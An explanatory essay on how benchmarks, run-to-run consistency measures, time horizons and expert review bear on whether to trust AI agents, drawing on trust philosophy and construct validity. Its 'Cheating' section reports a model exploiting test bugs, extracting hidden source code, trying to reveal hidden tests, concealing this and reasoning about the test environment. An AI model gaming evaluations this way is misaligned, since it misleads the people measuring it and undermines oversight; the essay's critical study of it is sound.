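# Verifying the Capability of AI Agents: What Tests and Expert Review Can Show About Whether to Trust Them

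## What it means to trust an AI agent because its competence has been verified

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings to carry out tasks of several steps with limited human input. A chatbot can answer a question about a tax deadline, but an agent with access to a firm's bank records, email and tax software might prepare and file the whole return. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of it. Other software passes the model's output to a browser, a database or a payment system and feeds the results back to the model.

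Developers usually vouch for an agent in one of two ways. They may report its score on a standardised test, usually called a benchmark for AI systems, in which every test-taker gets the same problems and is scored the same way. Or they may ask qualified people to judge the agent's actual work, such as doctors for a medical agent or accountants for one that keeps books. Both are meant to show competence, a stable ability to do well across a stated range of tasks and conditions, rather than a single good performance. How much trust such evidence can support is partly an old question about human experts, which philosophers and management scholars had studied for decades before AI agents were available.

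### Why users depend on verification

Most people who use an agent cannot judge its work for themselves. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) build on the philosopher John Hardwig's point from the 1980s that nobody has the time, ability or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others tell them. The researchers expect agents to deepen this dependence because agents can produce information faster than people can verify it, and because how a model weighs conflicting sources remains largely opaque. A user who checked every step would also save little by delegating the task.

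Looking inside an AI system does little to help a user decide whether to trust it. A shop owner with full access to a model's inner workings would still not know whether to sign the tax return. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, separates two meanings of the common complaint that algorithms are opaque. The first is that an algorithm has so many functions, variables and data that little can be said about why it behaves as it does. The second is that no person or group can know which of those elements mattered to a given output.

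### Reliance and trust

The modern philosophical discussion of trust owes much to Annette Baier, who complained that moral philosophers had hardly written about it. Her *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argues that trusting people differs from merely relying on them because it also involves depending on their good will. If someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They still rely on the shop, perhaps on its owner's concern for his profits, but they no longer trust it as they did. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, much less betrayed them.

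Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B usually has some discretion over how to look after C. In one of her examples, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. Even if he means well, he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because he has taken charge of more than the parents left to him. An AI agent with a login to a firm's accounts has similar discretion.

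Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wrote about people at work and gave the definition that much later research uses. Trust, for them, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They name three grounds for it:

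- *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a specific domain.
- *Benevolence* is the extent to which the truster believes that the other wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it.
- *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

A person can have some of the three qualities of ability, benevolence and integrity without having the others. Suppose a junior employee is choosing a mentor. A brilliant and scrupulous manager with no particular attachment to her might use what she confides about her mistakes in whatever way helps the company. A kind manager with no political sense might damage her career while trying to help it. Ability is also limited to particular tasks, since a fine analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Mayer and colleagues therefore insist that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete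 until it specifies what they are trusted to do. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees don't bring bad news to a boss who always punishes the person who delivers it, because they can predict how he will react.

Test scores and expert reviews mainly provide evidence about ability, and may provide little or none about the other two grounds for trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes this gap as the difference between performance trust and moral trust. In its military example, a system's skill at acquiring targets may provide no evidence about its moral characteristics.

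### How a layperson can choose an expert

Even on ability alone, a layperson faces an awkward problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and who has no opinions of his own in the field, or none he feels entitled to use. Can he have good reason to believe one of them over the other? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and their criticisms of each other;
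- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

The arguments are hard for a novice to use because only an expert can assess many of their premises. A novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not, which is an indirect and inconclusive sign that the first side has more expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because a well-coached witness gives them too. The warning should be stronger for AI agents because, as Marchal and colleagues point out, language models can produce coherent, authoritative-sounding text even when its content is false, and the reasoning a model displays may be a plausible after-the-fact justification of its answer.

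Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a question that is beyond a layperson at one time can be easy to answer later. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Likewise, a driver who could never have diagnosed a fault can see that the car now starts. Some of these successes are very unlikely to be luck, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands.

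A benchmark score is in effect an artificial track record. Someone who could not have solved the problems can use the answer key to count the right answers, just as someone who could not have predicted an eclipse can wait to see whether it happens. But the astronomer's record consists of predictions about events that people wanted to know about, whereas a test-writer chose the benchmark's problems, and usually chose ones to which somebody already knew the answer. A track record is also evidence about whatever produced it, and a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight and keep the name, whereas human experts change slowly.

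Expert review supplies appraisal by meta-experts and, where several reviewers concur, agreement. Goldman is careful about how much agreement is worth. Let H be the claim that a tax return is correct, and suppose that reviewer X has already accepted it. A second reviewer, Y, adds evidence only if

P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is true) > P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H is false).

Y must have some chance of catching an error that X missed. The devoted followers of a guru fail this condition, so even a thousand of them add no evidence to the guru's own view. Reviewers who see each other's marks before giving their own come close to failing it. Goldman adds that people in the same field often take their views from common sources, so a novice should not assume that they are independent.

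A score or a favourable review doesn't show whether the people behind it had an interest in the result. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer that runs or pays for the evaluation of its own agent is in a similar position to the drug companies, and a buyer has to find out separately who paid for the evaluation.

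How far any of this helps is disputed. Goldman calls his conclusion mixed and concedes that a juror cannot research the record of each expert witness. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that assessing the experts is more promising than trying to settle the issue oneself, but is more pessimistic about whether a layperson can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgement. The user of an AI agent has an advantage over Goldman's novice. The user often only has to decide whether to hand over a particular job, rather than choose between rival experts, and testers can run an agent on far more problems than any human candidate would sit through.

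### Whether a good record is enough

Goldman also originated process reliabilism. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes this as the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to give true results in the relevant circumstances. The believer need not understand the process. Most people who read a thermometer could not say how it works, but their beliefs about the temperature can still be justified. The view is attractive for AI because it does not require users to understand how an opaque agent works. If the agent is right often enough, its user has good reason to act on its output. That reason is defeasible, which means that further information can cancel it.

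Reliabilism has some uncomfortable results when followed strictly. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a system that recommends treatments better than she does. Reliabilism seems to require her to defer to the system. The paper concludes that the theory cannot settle such disagreements, at least for now.

Durán, who developed the version known as computational reliabilism, does not accept that a track record is enough. By reliability he means a propensity, or what the algorithm would do across an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial traits. It was about 95% accurate. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned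 labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a model merely fits the quirks of its data. Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that a man is a criminal because of his face, however accurate the network is. He would look for further indicators of reliability, such as scrutiny by people competent to judge the method and a basis in sound scientific practice, much as we trust a microscope partly because we know the laws of optics behind it.

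A reliabilist could reply that the network's record was the wrong kind because it came from one small collection of photographs. Durán also wonders whether the accuracy would hold up on a larger and more varied set. Either way, a high score is evidence about cases like those tested, and someone has to argue separately that the next case is like them.

Other writers object to the word trust itself. According to *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), an AI system has no motives, so it cannot have good will toward a patient or take on the obligations that trust creates. The paper argues that blaming the system for a fatal misdiagnosis would be misguided, and it compares trusting the system to trusting a natural phenomenon. Mayer and colleagues had said much the same about farmers, who take a risk on the weather but do not trust it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) asks what it could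 mean to feel betrayed by your car, though it also notes that most writers regard AI systems as more than simple artefacts. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) takes a third position, that the trust is between the user and the developers, deployers and lawmakers behind the system.

Much of the dispute over whether people can trust an AI agent is about vocabulary, though the objectors have a good case on blame. A user must still decide whether to hand over a tax return. For that decision, it helps to define reliance as acting on the expectation that something will perform, without assuming anything about its motives or commitments. Trust can then mean reliance that exposes a person to harm and assumes the agent is both able and disposed to do what the person expects. "Disposed" here means that the agent regularly behaves that way. The term replaces benevolence and integrity without attributing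 either to a machine, and moral responsibility stays with the people who build and deploy the system.

### Google DeepMind's standard of competence

Marchal and colleagues also judge agents by their behavior and set aside whether agents hold beliefs. They write about the "epistemic AI agent", which pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and changes the information available to other people. They first require such an agent to have *demonstrable epistemic competence*, the ability to understand and evaluate knowledge in different domains, which includes judging how reliable a piece of evidence is.

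Trusting an AI agent because its competence has been verified requires much more than a high score on a question-and-answer test. The paper acknowledges that existing benchmarks cover factual recall and reasoning in fields such as law and medicine, but it calls for agreed thresholds in each domain before wide deployment. It suggests expert-supervised evaluations that check outcomes and include deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. Where no single answer is correct, the agent should be able to separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, explain why a debate exists, and recognise a firm consensus even when a vocal fringe rejects it.

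Competence in this sense must also last as the world changes. An agent that learns of the election of Pope Leo XIV should update anything else that depended on who the pope was, such as its account of the Catholic church's views. Since agents increasingly get information from other agents, the authors would also test whether an agent can judge those sources and trace a claim back through the agents that passed it on. They see a limit to marking answers. If agents come to know more than people do in some field, assessors will have to judge instead whether the agents' reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

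The framework describes what agents ought to demonstrate and leaves others to agree on the thresholds. Goldman's novice would also note that its authors work for a company that builds such agents, although calling for more evidence than current benchmarks provide hardly serves that company's interests. Even fully verified competence would meet only the first of the framework's three requirements. The second is falsifiability, which means that an agent should set out its grounds so that people can check them and prove the conclusion wrong. The third is a set of behaviours that the framework calls epistemically virtuous, including honesty about the limits of what the agent knows.

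### The argument from verified competence

Suppose a shop owner who cannot follow the tax code wants to hire an accountant. The candidate has a high mark in her professional exams, and two other accountants have praised her work. Most people would hand over the books at this point. Put an AI agent in her place and the reasoning behind that step comes to this:

1. The agent's score is honest and repeatable.
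2. The test, or the experts, measure the competence in question.
3. That competence extends to the situations in which people will use the agent.
4. The agent recognises cases beyond its competence, and uses its abilities only as intended.

Therefore, reliance on the agent is justified, up to a stated level of stakes.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The accountant might have seen the exam paper in advance, or passed on her fifth attempt. The exam might test memory for rules when the job is preparing returns, which psychologists would call a problem of construct validity. The shop might open a branch abroad, where the rules she learned don't cover the work and she has to use judgement. Or she might fail to mention that foreign tax is beyond her, or move the owner's savings into a fund she admires, as in the purple nursery example.

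Extra evidence for one premise does not support the others. Running the same test a thousand times makes the score more certain but provides no evidence about the foreign branch. The first three premises concern ability, while the fourth also concerns the dispositions that stand in for benevolence and integrity.

With a human accountant, the owner can assume much of the third and fourth premises without further testing. People who can pass the exam have usually also learned to recognize when a situation is odd, and they have a career to lose. The exam was designed for such people. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, counts certified capabilities, such as a driving licence for a self-driving car, as a basis for trust because they signal that someone has evaluated the agent against established standards. The same certificate may provide less information about a machine if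 the examiners did not test for qualities that they could safely assume only in a person.

The clause about stakes follows Mayer and colleagues, who propose that people act on trust only when it exceeds the risk they see in the situation. As a rough calculation, suppose a correct piece of work saves the owner G and a mistake loses the owner L. Relying on the agent is then worthwhile, on average, only if the chance that it is right exceeds L / (G + L). If a mistake loses nine times what a success saves, the agent must be right more than 90% of the time, and if it loses ninety-nine times as much, more than 99%. The agent's chance of being right on the job at hand equals its test score only if the premises hold. An agent that is right 95% of the time on the job itself is good enough to sort receipts, where an error wastes a few minutes, but not to prepare a filing where the penalty is fifty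 times the fee it saves.

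## How far a test score can be believed

The first premise of the argument from verified competence is that the agent's score is honest and repeatable. But the number of problems an agent gets right depends on choices the testers made before the test began, and partly on luck.

### How a benchmark produces a score

The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a useful example because its makers described each step. They invented an online shop and an airline, with databases of customers, orders and flights, and wrote 115 tasks for the shop and 50 for the airline. In each task, a second language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's written rules and make the right change to the database. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the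 one a correct agent would have left and that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as a sum of money. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

Automatic marking like this is fast and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it can miss a mistake. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by sending off the return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

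The testers also choose a harness, the software that runs the model during a test and sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn that small details such as the spacing of the input text can shift a model's results considerably, and that an agent may fail because the harness is broken. When a language model plays the customer, it is part of the set-up too. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites an experiment on τ-bench's shop tasks in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulated customer.

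The number of attempts can matter even more. An agent that solves a certain problem half the time will pass about 94% of the time if it gets four tries and needs only one success, but only about 6% of the time if all four must succeed. Counting the best of several tries is fair when a programmer can test each solution and keep the one that works. It isn't fair for a task like filing a shop owner's taxes, where the owner can't submit several returns and keep the correct one.

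### Sampling error

Suppose an agent gets 90 out of 100 problems right. Those problems are a sample of the ones that the testers could have set, and a different hundred would have produced a somewhat different score. For a proportion p on n problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which here is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 84% to 96%. This formula is slightly off for scores close to 100%, and a common correction, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 95%. An owner who needs the agent to be right more than 90% of the time can't tell from this evidence whether it is good enough.

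Adding more problems reduces the uncertainty slowly. An agent that gets 360 out of 400 right has an interval of about 87% to 93%, so quadrupling the number of problems only halves the uncertainty. Many agent benchmarks have far fewer than 400 problems because each one takes so long to build. If an agent solved 45 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

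These intervals also assume that the testers drew the problems at random from the work in question. But testers usually take the problems they can find or write, and the ones that a program can mark. The intervals therefore only cover how much the score could vary by chance with a different random draw of problems.

### Consistency across runs

An agent can pass a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Language models usually choose each piece of text with some randomness. Even when testers set that randomness to zero, results can vary because of rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers. Consistency is how often an agent succeeds when testers repeat a task under the same conditions.

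Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of it called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. If the testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, they estimate the chance for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs, for example, the estimate for two successes in a row is 15/28, or 54%.

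Two agents can both succeed on 90% of runs, and so get the same ordinary benchmark score, but differ in how reliably they repeat a success. If every run of the first agent is an independent draw with the same chance of success, its chance of eight successes in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the second agent always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, makes the difference easier to see by dividing pass^k by the success rate on single runs. That ratio is 0.48 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

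Real agents fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single runs of the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If runs were independent and every task had the same chance of success, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so many of its failures must have been on the same tasks each time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, shows a similar mixture for an agent built on a later model, GPT-5. On programming tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

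It matters to the owner of a tax return whether the agent's errors are predictable or random. An owner who learns that the agent fails only on returns with foreign income can send those returns to an accountant. If it fails at random, somebody has to check every return, and there is little point in using the agent. But consistent errors are also dangerous, because an agent that misreads a rule will misread it for every customer.

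In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the most thorough recent study of the problem, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files, and part of τ-bench. For each task they computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. An airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five runs scores 0.04.

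Agreement between runs was low for all 15 models. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but the researchers' overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. It showed moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. That measure also covers factors such as whether an agent can handle a rephrased request ("end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription"). Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem.

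An agent that is always right is also always consistent, so one objection is that better models will fix this by themselves. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Their reply seems right for now, though it gets weaker as accuracy rises. They acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The newest models they tested were from the same generation as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so their results don't establish how consistent the strongest agents of late 2026 are.

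### Time horizons and the choice of success rate

METR's best-known measure depends openly on how much success the testers require. It first times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and then runs each agent six times on every task. A task's difficulty is the time it takes a person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. One can write the curve as

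P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. At an 80% success rate, its horizon is only about 3 hours. Both figures describe the same runs, so the required success rate determines whether the agent seems able to do two days' work or only a morning's.

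Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. Extending the curve through those two points gives a horizon of a little over an hour at 90% success and about four minutes at 99%. These estimates are rough because the 16 hours is only a lower bound and the curve may not hold so far out. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow much as those at 50% and 80% do. Even if that is right, a user with a high-stakes job still needs to know what the horizon is today.

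The measure is also weak for very long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

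Critics think even the 80% figures overstate what agents can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data on its own research work to argue that agents there manage much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which rarely comes with complete instructions and a program to mark the result.

### Faulty and leaked problems

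The problems in a test are often faulty. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of programming agents. Its 500 problems come from bug reports in open-source projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and passes if its own repair satisfies a set of tests that it can't see. To exclude faulty problems, OpenAI chose the 500 in 2024 from a set of 1,699, each of which three software engineers had reviewed.

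Many of the problems that they kept were faulty all the same. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes how it went back to the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers looked at each one, and a second team checked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

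- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests called for a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem statement never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One agent-facing description covered a single bug, while the tests checked the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the hardest problems, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If no agent could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, which is about three points above the best reported score of 80.9%.

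Leaks, by contrast, push scores up. The bug reports and their repairs are public, so they can end up in a model's training text. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that wasn't in the problem statement. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

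OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

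If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with the top score of 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of these are easy to pass because their tests accept an incomplete repair. The model may have passed others by making a lucky guess or remembering the original code, although OpenAI had found fewer and milder leaks in this benchmark than in the older one.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones count. But its first audit includes examples that anyone can check against the public code, and others had doubts too. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June, a month before OpenAI's second audit.

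Tests outside programming also have flawed tasks. The Princeton team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one airline test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Doing nothing can pass when the right response is to refuse the customer, because both leave the database unchanged. GPT-4o, which attempted the tasks with tools, scored about 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks when the benchmark came out.

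### Cheating

An agent can also pass a sound problem without solving it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests.

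METR then had to decide how to count those runs. Its three estimates of the 50% time horizon were these:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The first of the three estimates put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last put it at nearly seven weeks of human work. METR doesn't consider any of them robust.

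The usual rule, which counts every cheat as a failure, makes sense for someone who wants to use the agent. If a bookkeeping agent balances the accounts by inventing an entry, the owner has no use for the result. But the rule may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, which is what someone worried about dangerous abilities needs to know. Excluding the cheating runs instead left no data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the interval went past 11,000 hours.

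METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have found a different rate. METR could only count the cheating it noticed, and Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. Sol also sometimes reasoned about the test environment, which raises the separate worry that an agent may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Self-reported scores

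Most users first see a score in the developer's own announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. The nonprofit behind the benchmark tested the model, but the score fell to 62.7% in the nonprofit's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The higher figure may still be honest, but a buyer needs to know which harness produced it and whether the product comes with the same one.

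It therefore helps to ask who ran the test and who else could repeat it. Anyone can download the public problems of SWE-Bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, has run them on models from different developers. In its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model works in the same plain harness, with a command line and no special tools. This makes the scores comparable and prevents developers from choosing the harness, but it may also understate the ability of an agent whose developer has built better tools for it. Broken problems make a score unreliable no matter who runs the test, and OpenAI later disowned the benchmark CAIS used.

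### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Testers can keep their problems private so that the answers don't leak into training data. OpenAI now favours this and points to its GDPval benchmark, for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. But secrecy makes faults harder to find. Outsiders could read τ-bench's airline tasks, which let them discover that almost half were wrong. Testers also have to send private problems to the model, and when another company runs it, they depend on that company not to keep a copy. For models that anyone can download, METR uses only providers that agree to retain no data.

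Repeating each task reduces the effect of luck from one run to the next, but it takes a lot of testing. Six runs of each task mean over a thousand runs for METR, some of them on tasks that would take a person days. Repetition doesn't reduce the effect of luck in the choice of problems, since five runs of 26 tasks are still a sample of 26 tasks. It also doesn't correct a faulty answer key, which will mark a correct answer wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that testers also vary the wording of the request and the format of the data between runs, which at least shows whether success depends on such details.

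A person who reads the transcripts, the full record of what the agent did, can catch cheating and faulty problems that scores don't show. METR searches its runs for suspicious behaviour, partly with language models, and has several people review what turns up. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Reviewers still have to recognise a trick, and AI helpers may miss some of what people find. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the investigation that relied on AI agents found 49 fewer broken tasks than the engineers did. Testers who use a language model to mark results ought to measure how far it agrees with human markers, but Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on testing agents reported no measure of agreement between markers that corrected for chance.

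Using outside testers removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

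METR had much deeper access at Anthropic later in the year, when it spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

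## Whether a test measures the competence it is named for

Suppose an AI agent gets 92% on an accountancy exam, and outsiders repeat the test, find no leaked questions and get the same result. The shop owner knows how well the agent answers exam questions, but not whether it can do the shop's accounts. To infer that from the score, the owner needs the second premise of the argument from verified competence, that the test measures the competence in question. Psychologists developed ways to examine such claims decades ago, when they had to show that their tests of intelligence and personality measured anything.

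### Kinds of validity

Some abilities are easy to test directly. An employer who wants a fast typist can measure how fast applicants type. Anxiety and intelligence can't be measured directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such an attribute a "construct", meaning one that psychologists suppose people have and that affects how they do on a test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute its users say it measures.

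"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" uses an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety as its main example. Students who score high on it also have sweatier palms when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. But perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. The investigator therefore looks for more evidence and finds that the scores match fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and have almost nothing to do with social class or career aims. Anxiety now looks like a better explanation than ambition, although no single correlation proves it.

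Psychologists have names for the different kinds of evidence:

- *Content validity* means that the problems are a fair sample of the work. A tax exam that only covers salaries lacks it if the job is to prepare a shop's returns.
- *Predictive validity* means that scores forecast something that matters later. An employer may have no interest in whether workers can arrange blocks, but will still use a block test if people who do well on it turn out to be good at the job.
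- *Convergent validity* means that scores agree with other measures of the same thing, as the anxiety scores agreed with the fraternity brothers' ratings.
- *Discriminant validity* means that scores agree less with measures of other things. If a bookkeeping test puts candidates in the same order as a vocabulary test, it may be testing vocabulary.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that predictive validity is not enough, because a test's correlation with one outcome supports predictions of only that outcome. Counsellors often have to forecast how someone will behave in a situation that nobody has studied, and for that they need some idea of what the test measures. A buyer of an AI agent needs the same understanding whenever the job differs from the test.

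### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, later suggested setting out the case for a test as a chain of inferences and checking each one. The American bar exam is a useful example. In the Uniform Bar Examination, the version that most states have used, candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions, write six essays and draft two legal documents from a file of papers. Suppose a candidate scores 290 out of 400.

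1. *Scoring* goes from her answers to the 290. It fails if the answer key is wrong or a marker misreads an essay.
2. *Generalisation* goes from the 290 to the score she would get on average over many similar exams. It fails if this year's questions happened to suit her.
3. *Extrapolation* goes from exams to legal work. It fails if people who write good essays about contracts can't find out from a confused client what the two sides agreed.
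4. *Decision* goes from her ability to the licence. It depends on where the state sets the pass mark, and on how it weighs the harm that bad lawyers do against the loss of good ones whom it turns away.

Faulty test items threaten scoring, and small samples threaten generalisation. An exam could have neither problem and still fail at extrapolation. Exam boards can strengthen extrapolation by making the exam more like the job, but realistic tasks take longer, so each candidate does fewer of them, which weakens generalisation. Agent benchmarks face the same trade-off, which is one reason METR has so few very long tasks.

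### What benchmark makers check

Makers of AI benchmarks often do little to show that their tests measure what they are supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. A team of 29 specialists answered the same 21 questions about each selected paper.

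About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so roughly 41% of all the papers had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

The developers of the benchmarks often chose problems for convenience. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get, and only 17% used any random sampling. The reviewers give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

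More than a third of the benchmarks reused material from human exams or other existing sources. Examiners don't repeat a question in different words, because a student who knows the answer will give it each time. A language model's answer can change with the wording, and an exam written for people won't reveal this. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required answers in a special format, so a model may unfairly fail a question when its answer is right but its format is wrong.

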